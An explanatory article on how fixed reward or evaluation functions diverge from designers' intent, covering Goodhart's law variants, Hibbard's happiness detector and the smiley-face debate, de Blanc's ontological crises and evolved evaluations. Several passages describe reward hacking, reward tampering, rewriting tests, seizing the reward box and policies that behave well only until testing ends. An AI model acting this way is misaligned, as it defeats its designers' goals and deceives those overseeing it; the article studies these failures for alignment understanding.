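# How an Agent's Fixed Evaluation Function Can Diverge from What Its Designers Want

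## What a built-in evaluation function is

In artificial intelligence, an evaluation function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model. Its designers write the rule, or fit it to examples, before the agent starts to learn, and the agent's learning does not change it. The agent learns to behave in ways that lead to high numbers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, the evaluation function is called the *reward function*.

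In this arrangement, people decide what counts as a good result, and the machine works out how to get one. Problems arise when the rule people wrote doesn't match the result they had in mind. This happens often enough that Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating a reward function as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for what the designers want rather than a definition of it.

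### A robot, a floor and three different numbers

When a robot tidies a flat, the *state* at any moment is where the robot is, where each toy and chair is, and how full the battery is. The robot performs an *action*, such as rolling forward or lifting a toy, which leads to a new state. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible new state. For example, gripping a toy might work nine times in ten and knock it under the sofa the other time. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training is a search for a good policy.

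Suppose the designers score the flat by the share of the floor that is bare, from 0 (completely covered) to 1 (nothing on it). The robot collects this score at every time step. Later scores count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the total, which researchers call the *return*, is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point today. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return ("expected" because chance plays a part in the transitions). States, actions, transition probabilities, a starting point, rewards and a discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the field and the one that Karwowski and colleagues use.

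When a child spreads a train set over half the living-room floor, the evaluation function assigns this state 0.5. It only scores the state, without predicting what will happen next.

The *value function* forecasts the return that will follow from a state if the robot keeps to its policy. Say the robot needs three steps to pack the trains away, and the floor stays bare afterwards. It collects 0.5 three times and then 1 for ever, which comes to about 8.6 after discounting. A robot whose policy is to leave the trains alone collects 0.5 for ever, which comes to 5. So a state has a single score, but its value depends on the robot's policy. The robot learns an estimate of the value function from experience rather than having the function built in, and early in training the estimate can be badly wrong.

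The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Here it is something like a flat that is pleasant to live in. By that standard, the trains should stay where they are until the child has finished with them.

People mix these three up because each is, loosely, a measure of how good a situation is. But they go wrong in very different ways. A mistake in the value function is an ordinary learning error, and practice tends to shrink it. With a mistake in the evaluation function, practice makes things worse: the more accurate the robot's forecasts become, the more reliably it packs the trains away, because 8.6 is more than 5. (It is also possible for the reward to be right and for the agent to learn to pursue something else that merely went along with reward in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and it is a separate problem.)

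*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in current language models, defines a reward as misspecified when the proxy fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. This definition is more useful than the survey's *proxy gap*, the difference between the score and the true objective. Taken literally, the proxy gap is too strict, because if the designers had scored the floor from 0 to 100, every number would change but the robot would behave exactly as before. Karwowski and colleagues apply the ranking idea to whole policies. This matters because a policy combines many situations, and a score can rank single situations perfectly but still get the trade-offs wrong, for instance by making ten minutes of spotless floor worth more than a day of decent floor.

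Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when an agent gets a high proxy score through behaviour that does badly on the true objective.

### What the function takes as input

"The share of the floor that is bare" hides a decision. Bare according to what?

In the textbook model, the reward function takes the state itself as input. This is easy in a simulator, where the programmer has access to every variable. In a real flat, the designers have only a camera, so the function takes an *observation* instead and computes the share of bare floor in the picture. A score of 1 may then come from a bare floor, or from a camera that has slipped and points at a blank wall.

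A function can also take the whole history of what the agent has done and observed. This lets designers score things that no single moment shows, such as whether the trains went back into the box they came from, or whether the robot broke a vase an hour ago and swept up the pieces. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the best-known model with this feature, AIXI, which is Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a learning agent. AIXI sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and each reward can depend on everything that came before. The longer input lets designers score more things, but its information about the world still comes only from the camera's pictures.

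Designers also choose how the agent uses the number. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a box inside the agent that issues rewards. An agent that aims for high output from the box has a reason to seize control of it. In a different design, which they take from Daniel Dewey, the agent runs the expected outcome of each plan through the box before acting. The current box then scores any plan to tamper with it, and that score will usually be poor. This is an improvement, but the designers still have to put the right function in the box.

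### Goodhart's law

What happened to the train set is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked with Andrew Crockett on the demand for money, and they found a fairly stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If that relation was reliable, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, without direct limits on bank lending. In 1971 the authorities dropped the limits. Lending and the broad money supply then grew much faster than the relation predicted, and within a couple of years it had broken down. Goodhart's explanation was largely that banks were now free to compete for deposits and offered much better rates, which gave people reasons to hold money that were not reflected in the old data.

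Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He had written the paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In its original form, the law holds that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

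Goodhart's law applies even when the correlation is not a fluke. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

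Karwowski and colleagues explain that, under Goodhart's law, as a learning agent gets better at raising the proxy, the true objective first improves and then, past some point, gets worse. The tidying robot starts by picking up dirty socks and crisp packets, as people want, but once those are gone, raising its score further can make the room worse. The severity of the decline depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution and a strong one when they have heavier tails than the goal itself.

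Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that several mechanisms hide behind the one name. They write G(s) for the true goal in state s and M(s) for the measure. Somebody who cannot compute G accepts only the states in which M reaches some threshold. That kind of selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant needs an intervention in the world, and the adversarial one needs a second agent with aims of its own. With the robot, they look like this:

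- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise: if M equals G plus a random error, the highest scores owe some of their height to luck. Designers who try fifty cleaning routines for a week each and keep the top scorer have partly selected for the week with the most flattering camera errors.
- In extremal Goodhart, a relation that holds across the ordinary range fails at the far end of it. Among ordinary flats the barer floors belong to the tidier homes, but a perfect score belongs to an empty flat, and a capable enough robot carries the chairs out to the landing.
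- Causal Goodhart arises when the link between measure and goal runs through something else, so that pushing up the measure directly leaves the goal where it was. Bare floors and easily found keys both come from people putting things away, and a robot that sweeps everything under the bed produces the bare floor without helping anyone find their keys.
- Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent that exploits the measure for its own ends. A teenager who would rather not do laundry learns that the camera cannot see behind the sofa, and the dirty clothes pile up there while the score stays high.

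*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant in this list does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The first objection seems historically right. When the designers pick a lucky routine, the camera is exactly as accurate as before, whereas at the Bank of England the relation itself changed because the banks responded to the new policy. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. The regressional variant is still worth including for anyone building an evaluation function, since it is the only one that nobody can avoid, because any inexact score, under enough selection, will overstate how good the winners are.

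In the adversarial variant, the second agent can arise from the training itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a rich enough space of policies is bound to find some that carry out adversarial strategies, and that such a policy would have no reason to misbehave until testing was over. They also roughly order the variants by how much optimisation it takes to produce them, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If this order is correct, designers can't infer much about how a score will work for a strong agent from how well it has worked for a weak one.

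Work on language models gives the ordering some support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied *reward models*, which are learned functions that score a language model's answers. It illustrates the causal variant with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to credit length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, adversarial effects were not expected because the models involved were not powerful enough to produce them, and its results should not be extrapolated to models that are. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and *reward tampering*, which means raising the score by acting on the process that computes or reports it, among the typical patterns in agents that write code or use tools.

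### Why designers use one anyway

A fixed score is useful because people can often recognise a result they don't know how to produce. Anyone can check whether a shirt is folded, though nobody can write out the motor commands for folding one that has landed in a heap. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of machine translation, where it is easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system itself. A function is also faster, less expensive and more consistent than human judgement, which matters because an agent that learns by trial and error needs a very large number of trials scored.

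Companies that train language models also use such scores, and Wang and colleagues sort the methods by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the people with an AI judge. A third method uses a program that checks the output directly, for example by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one.

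Each of these methods still relies on a proxy. A reward model may give credit for an authoritative tone because that tone won approval in the comparisons. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. The checking program may be the most reliable of the three for the narrow thing it checks, but it gives a correct answer the same mark whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed. Learned functions also have a problem that hand-written ones do not have in quite the same form. Karwowski and colleagues note that a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still fail, because optimisation leads the agent into situations the data did not cover.

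Designers who let an agent choose its method because they do not know a good one also give up the chance to rule out bad ones in advance. A search that can find a new way of folding shirts can also find a way of scoring points that no engineer had thought of.

The tidying robot's failure is easy to explain afterwards. Its designers wanted a pleasant home but scored bare floor, because they assumed that anything lying on the floor was mess. Failures in real systems are rarely as easy to explain, but the same questions apply: what did the designers score, what did they want, and why did the two differ?

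## A built-in detector of human happiness

An obvious remedy for the tidying robot's failure is to score how happy the people are instead of how bare the floor is. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something similar for machines far more intelligent than humans.

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought that any set of laws was bound to be ambiguous, and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give the machine values that would steer what it learned. The main value would be love for all humans, and he described how to install it:

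1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into a more complex machine as its innate values, so that it receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The complex machine learns to predict future happiness, and the predictions serve as values too. Hibbard suggested doing the same with measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth.

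The simple machines learn to recognize happiness, and then the engineers freeze the result. The complex machine learns everything else, including how to make people happy, but it never relearns what counts as happiness. The frozen part is an evaluation function that takes observations as input, because it detects happiness from the faces, voices and posture that a camera and a microphone can pick up.

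Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because that could reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and a tenth person rates hers at 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if she dies. He recommended a mother's love as a model, since a mother values each child and attends to whichever one needs her. He also thought it dangerous to reward a machine for being with people, who may want to be left alone, and said it should be rewarded when people want to be with it.

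### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a powerful machine with such a detector would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Suppose the detector gives a drawing of a smile the same score as a smiling person. Pleasing a person takes years of food, company and medical care, and the person may still be miserable. A machine that can build things molecule by molecule could make an enormous number of drawings from the same material. If it adds up the scores, the drawings give a higher total. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Among the things that exist today, what looks like a smile usually belongs to a person, but that need not be true of the things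 such a machine could build.

Yudkowsky posted the draft to several mailing lists, and he and Hibbard argued about it by email in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed the kind of neural network that the chapter went on to discuss. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a detector that recognised expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. Finally, he said he had since replaced the 2001 design with a better one.

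The neural network in the first complaint comes from a story that Yudkowsky tells most fully in his later essay *Magical Categories*. The US Army wanted a program to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 of the photographs they had held back. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says that he never found an original source for the story, so it isn't evidence, but it illustrates that testing on held-back examples gives little protection when they share an accidental pattern with the training examples.

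Yudkowsky (2006) answered the complaint about neural networks the next day. He wrote that the problem applied to supervised learning in general (learning from examples that people have labelled), and that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoided it. He argued that anyone can say a different implementation would be fine, and that by the same standard he could claim that all a safe AI needs is a computer program and treat the choice of program as a detail.

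Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had to choose whether reinforcement learning led to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He argued that the tank network was simply stupid, and that a stupid machine would not take over galaxies. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public summary of his side, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

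### What labelled examples leave open

Yudkowsky's answer to the charge depends on the difference between telling two pictures apart and sorting them the way somebody wants. Telling them apart is trivial because their pixels differ, but nothing in the pixels marks a picture as a good example of a smile. In his example, the training set has three human smiles labelled as positive, and several dogs, cats and boats and a car labelled as negative. Years later the machine encounters more smiles, dogs and cats, along with galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that also accepts the molecular smiley faces both fit every label in the training set, so the labels can't be used to choose between them.

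A picture with only four pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. A rule for sorting pictures classifies each form as yes or no, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Labelling ten of the sixteen pictures eliminates every rule that disagrees with the labels, which leaves 2⁶ = 64. For each of the six unlabelled pictures, 32 of the remaining rules classify it as yes and 32 as no. The ten labels therefore carry no information about the other six pictures unless the learner already favours some rules over others, a preference called *inductive bias*. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the rules for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

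The counting argument establishes less than it may seem to. If only the number of possible rules mattered, no program could recognise a smile in a photograph it had not seen before, and many can. Real learners have inductive biases that often match ours, and the count shows that these biases determine which rule a learner picks. Hibbard was also right that even a simple network can learn to separate smileys from human faces if somebody puts smileys in the training set and labels them as negative. Yudkowsky's argument does not settle whether a given learner would classify smileys as smiling humans, because that depends on the learner's bias.

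Designers can correct for smileys by adding them to the training set. Yudkowsky's next example is a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face. Designers can add that too, but they can only label things that somebody has thought of.

High accuracy offers limited reassurance because the machine will search for high scores. Suppose the detector errs on one object in a million, which would be excellent for ordinary photographs. If the errors were evenly spread, a machine that considered a billion possible objects would meet about a thousand of them, and it would have a reason to build whichever of those objects was easiest to make. Hibbard's promise of better-than-human accuracy is about average performance, but the machine's behaviour would depend on the worst case it could find.

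In his last message of the exchange, Hibbard appealed to human consensus. He argued that people agree on classifications well enough to understand one another, and that almost everybody agrees a molecular smiley is not a human. He granted that some cases are ambiguous, but said a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify within the range people generally accept.

But that consensus depends on the purpose of the sorting. As *Magical Categories* points out, someone cataloguing paintings would correctly say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard rejects the smiley because he has the detector's purpose in mind, but the labels do not contain that purpose. In other cases, there is no consensus yet. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American whose severe brain damage led to a bitter public dispute over ending her life support. Labelled pictures of the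 living and the dead from ancient Greece could not settle her case, because the people labelling them had never needed to think about anyone in her condition. Hibbard's argument holds for the word "human" as people use it now, but it is weaker for the new borderline cases that a superintelligent machine would probably produce.

### Would a more intelligent machine correct the detector?

A superintelligent machine would probably know what Hibbard meant. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the machine being confused about people, and he says outright that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile.

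That knowledge can improve an agent's predictions without changing how it scores outcomes. Suppose the tidying robot becomes clever enough to predict correctly that packing away a half-built railway will annoy both the child and the designers. It still packs the trains away, because annoyance isn't part of its score. It may even use the prediction to choose a time when everyone is out. Similarly, a machine built to the 2001 design could know that its engineers never meant to reward smileys, but this knowledge would be part of its model of the world and would leave the detector that produces its score unchanged.

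Yudkowsky wrote in his first reply that "The AI *is* the code", meaning that there is no separate, sensible machine that reads the program and rejects it if it looks wrong. He thought people tend to imagine one because they judge stupidity by how far something is from their own aims. A galaxy full of smileys looks stupid to someone who wanted happy people, even though the detector would give it an excellent score.

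Philosophers call the general version of this claim the *orthogonality thesis*, which is due to Nick Bostrom. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states it as the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, and compares it to David Hume's separation of reason from morality. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it doesn't imply that engineers who aim for one goal will end up with another. Yudkowsky needs his separate argument about examples to support that. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) combines the two ideas in a later version of the smiley scenario. The machine makes real people smile while it is weak, everyone takes this as proof that the method works, and the machine builds smileys once it is able to. The contribution argues that cognitive power alone does not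 prevent this.

Part of Hibbard's position was stronger. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Under that condition, intelligence does improve the detector, because the machine is rewarded for using its intelligence to agree with humans. But the improvement depends on engineers choosing that reward, and the 2001 design did not include it.

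The design that Hibbard published in 2004 has two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the humans it currently recognises reinforces it. The other set learns behaviour, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently recognises it. Hibbard said in the emails that he now rejected hard-wired recognition. He wasn't certain that it would fail, but people might one day take other physical forms, and a detector that kept learning could adapt to them.

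Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the new design and the old one. He suggested that the machine would make molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smileys. This seems too quick, because the new design lets people correct the detector when a strange case turns up, which the old one did not. However, the new design is circular, because only agreement from recognised humans counts and the detector determines who is a recognised human. If it ever classifies the speakers as human, their approval would help confirm that classification, and they could outnumber everybody else.

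Whether people could stop this in time depends on how fast the machine gains its powers. Yudkowsky assumed a sharp change. In his scenario, the young machine cannot make smileys, so nobody tells it that smileys don't count. Once it can make them, it makes so many that they outweigh any human protest. If its powers grew more slowly, the machine would first produce a few odd objects, and its trainers would tell it to stop. The design that keeps learning could use this feedback, but the hard-wired one could not unless engineers replaced its detector.

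### A detector that works perfectly

Yudkowsky argues that the design fails even if the detector is flawless, accepting every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. With enough power, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies. The detector would be correct to accept them, because they would all be real human smiles. The mistake is using smiles to stand for happiness, and no amount of training on smiles would remove it.

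This applies most directly to a detector of outward signs, and Hibbard's later ideas went further than that. In his second message he listed six conditions for a scenario that he would accept as a fair test:

- The machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as humans change.
- It assigns dead people the lowest possible happiness.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason just to increase or reduce their number.
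- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what produces long-term happiness in each person.
- It models how people's interactions affect the happiness of each.

The condition about dead people repairs the fault Hibbard found in averages in 2001. In the group of ten, the unhappy woman's death now lowers the average from 7.4 to 7.2, because she counts as 0 instead of dropping out. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", and for his purpose he had a point. Five of the six conditions govern how the machine uses its judgements about happiness, and the first assumes that those judgements are right, which was the point in dispute. But he did not work through the stronger scenario, and Hibbard had reason to complain that his critic kept returning to the weaker one.

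Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses the smiley case and a similar one, in which a machine asked to make everybody happy rewires their brains so that they enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. Loosemore argues that people would take such a plan as a sign of insanity if a person proposed it, so it is odd to call a machine with the same plan superintelligent. This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligent", but changing the word wouldn't change what the machine did. The objection is stronger against the assumption that engineers would build the machine this way. They could connect its understanding of people to its choice of goals, for example by having it treat the score as evidence of what they want. But they would have to design that connection and make it work, because a machine doesn't acquire it just by getting better at prediction.

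Hibbard kept working on the problem. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he gives context for his answers with a passage on how hard it may be to specify what humans value. By then several researchers had moved away from rewards altogether. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents that only maximise reward, because they may hijack their own reward function, and considers agents with a *utility function* that assigns values to states of affairs. Such an agent would value happy people rather than pictures of happy people, but to do so it needs a model of the world that includes people, and such models can change.

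### When the agent replaces its model of the world

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, who also worked at the Singularity Institute, describes what can then go wrong. He uses *ontology* for the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, including the set of states the model allows. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new model may not refer to atoms at all. The goal function takes a list of moving atoms as input, and without that list it is undefined and returns no score. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

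The same thing could happen to a machine scored on the number of happy people if it came to describe the world in terms of particles and fields, with no category for "person".

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the score on what the agent perceives, so that it stays defined when the agent's model changes, because the set of possible perceptions doesn't change. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, does this by maximising the values in its reward channel, and a happiness detector that works from camera images has the same advantage. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate its source. A score on states can refer directly to what the designers want, but it becomes undefined if those states disappear from the model.

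### From four positions to five

In his own small example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions, numbered here 1 to 4 from the left. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps into an end wall. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither". Its goal is to stand at the right end, so position 4 scores 1 and the others score 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. Where should it stand?

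Most people would say the right end. To get this answer without appealing to common sense, de Blanc looks for a translation φ ("phi") from new states to old ones. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying the old score *U* to the result, written *U* ∘ φ. A new state may correspond partly to several old ones, so φ assigns probabilities to the old states, and the new score is the average of their scores weighted by those probabilities.

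To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map back from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. Each action *x* has a table of transition probabilities, T₀ˣ in the old model and T₁ˣ in the new one, and each model has a table, A₀ or A₁, of what the sensor reports in each state. A good pair of maps should let either model stand in for the other:

- Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should match the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
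- The same should hold in the other direction, with φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ.
- The sensor readings should agree, with A₀φ close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true probabilities are *p* and the approximate ones are *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. It is zero for a perfect match and grows when *q* gives little probability to things that do happen. The method adds up all the divergences and searches for the maps with the smallest total. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, so that the sizes don't fit. The paper's prose gives the version above.)

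De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It got stuck in several different places, and the best result of ten runs was this:

| New position | Matching old position | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. Although nobody specified which end was which, the program matched the ends because the sensor readings and the effects of bumping into the wall agree there.

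The translation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, a step right from position 3 always leads to position 4. Translated into the old model, position 3 becomes old position 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and a step right leads to old position 3 or 4. Translating this result back with the paper's figures gives a probability of only 0.36 for new position 4, the correct answer, and about 0.50 for the right end of the corridor. Even without a step, translating the middle position into the old model and back returns it to itself with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc's observation that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information is therefore true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

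This did no harm because the goal was at an end of the corridor. If the goal were instead a charging socket at old position 3, it would be two steps from the left end of the old corridor and one step from the right end. In the new corridor those are different places, positions 3 and 4. The published map gives position 4 a score of 1 and position 3 a score of 0.496, so the agent goes to position 4. If the electrician placed the socket by measuring two steps from the left-hand door, the agent ends up beside a blank wall. The old goal specified "position 3" but not the reason for choosing it, just as the labels on the smiles didn't include why the smiles were good. De Blanc comes close to this point when he allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stop one step short of the right end of the longer corridor, which is where it would go if its goal had really been to stand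 three steps from the left end.

The method compares how the two models behave, so it can preserve a goal only to the extent that the goal depends on that behaviour. If the new model splits an old state into two, and the designers cared about the difference between them, someone has to supply more information.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, limited to models with finitely many states, and impossible to compute for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and he left open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. Commenters on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, were harsher. One thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for an algorithm "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why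 he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if *p* and *q* are swapped. De Blanc fixes the order by treating each model's own tables as the true distributions, but he does not explain why he prefers this measure to others.

In practice, he expected programmers to write the score for one model that they understood, then translate it to a family of other models before switching the agent on. If the agent later arrived at a model outside that family, as the classical physicist did with quantum theory, it would need a new translation, which the programmers would have had no chance to check.

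## Inherited and hand-written rewards: simulated creatures and the hungry-thirsty task

Animals also start life with evaluations that they did not learn. Newborn babies like sugar and dislike bitter tastes, and nobody has to teach a child to dislike being burned. Natural selection, rather than an engineer, produced these likes and dislikes. Animals that enjoyed harmful things tended to leave fewer descendants, so the more useful evaluations persisted.

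Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, reproduced this process on a computer. They worked at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, and wanted to know whether creatures could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. Their simulated world is a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls to bump into and trees to shelter in. Each creature has two small neural networks:

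- The *evaluation network* takes in what the creature senses and gives out one number for how good the situation is. The creature inherits this network and keeps it unchanged until it dies.
- The *action network* decides which way the creature moves. The creature inherits its starting settings, and learning then changes them.

The reward is the change in the evaluation from one step to the next. If a creature's situation scores 0.4 before it steps north and 0.6 afterward, the reward is positive, and the learning algorithm makes the same move more likely in similar situations. It repeats the adjustment until the action network produces the successful move again by itself, up to a limit of twenty times. If the score drops, the algorithm adjusts the network in the opposite direction until the network produces a different move.

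The programmers never wrote down what should score well. A creature dies when its energy or health runs out, and it reproduces if it has eaten enough. If its evaluation network gives high scores to carnivores, the creature learns to approach them and will probably be eaten before it has offspring, so that network disappears from the population. Combining learning within a lifetime with selection across generations is called *evolutionary reinforcement learning*. Evolution has no goals, but survival and reproduction play the same role here as the designers' true objective did for the tidying robot.

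### How well the creatures did

Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both learned and evolved with creatures that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random networks, or wandered at random. Populations that both learned and evolved were the most successful at surviving to the end of the simulation.

This result is well known, but the published evidence for it is thin. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original paper has no statistical tests or measures of variation and leaves out the learning rates and the code. They rebuilt the world on a 100-by-100 grid, filled the gaps with their own choices, and ran each kind of creature 4,000 times. Each run ended when every creature was dead or after 2,000 steps.

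| Kind of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps | Runs with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The combination came first again, but it led learning alone by only about 60 steps. Creatures that only learn have evaluation networks that selection has never tuned, yet they achieved about 70% of the combination's improvement over a random walk. Evolution alone did worse than a random walk. The short runs may explain part of this, since selection needs many generations and 2,000 steps allow few.

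Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. When both kinds of population learned and evolved, the rule-based ones survived about 200 steps longer. Even rule-based creatures that only learned survived about 74 steps longer than neural creatures that learned and evolved. In this version of the world, the kind of learner mattered at least as much as whether it inherited its evaluation.

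### Wrong evaluations that survive

Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They attributed this partly to *shielding*, in which an inherited evaluation is wrong but is not selected against because something else about the creature protects the creature from the consequences.

Suppose a creature's evaluation network gives carnivores a high score, but its action network has inherited a strong tendency to walk away from them. The creature rarely gets close enough to a carnivore to be rewarded, so it lives as long as its neighbours and passes the bad evaluation on. More such errors can build up over the generations. They become dangerous if the inherited tendency weakens, or if the creatures have to learn something new and the evaluation network starts to affect their behaviour again.

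Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a good evaluation function, because the behaviour may come almost entirely from the agent's starting habits.

### Why at least one evaluation has to be innate

Inherited evaluations can be wrong, but Batali and Grundy (1996) explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* why a creature cannot learn all its evaluations and must start with at least one. A creature that changes its behaviour by learning needs an evaluation to tell which changes are improvements. If it learned that evaluation too, it would need another to guide that learning, and so on without end.

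The argument allows for many learned goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, examines how an agent might create its own objectives, and proposes a higher-order objective, defined by features of the agent, that governs which goals it selects. But the agent still needs that higher-order objective before it can choose any goals. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) is closer to Ackley and Littman because it avoids permanent objectives set by the modeller and uses survival to decide which rewards are good.

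Batali and Grundy also thought Ackley and Littman had made the problem rather easy. The evaluation network in the original world received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which creatures died and which reproduced. A network that gave high scores to high health and energy would have been close to correct.

In their own worlds, the creature's only input is the number of its current state, written as four binary digits. In one world, each action flips one digit, and the creature gains fitness when exactly two of the digits are 1 and loses it when three or four are. Nothing in the input marks two 1s as good, so a preference for them has to evolve.

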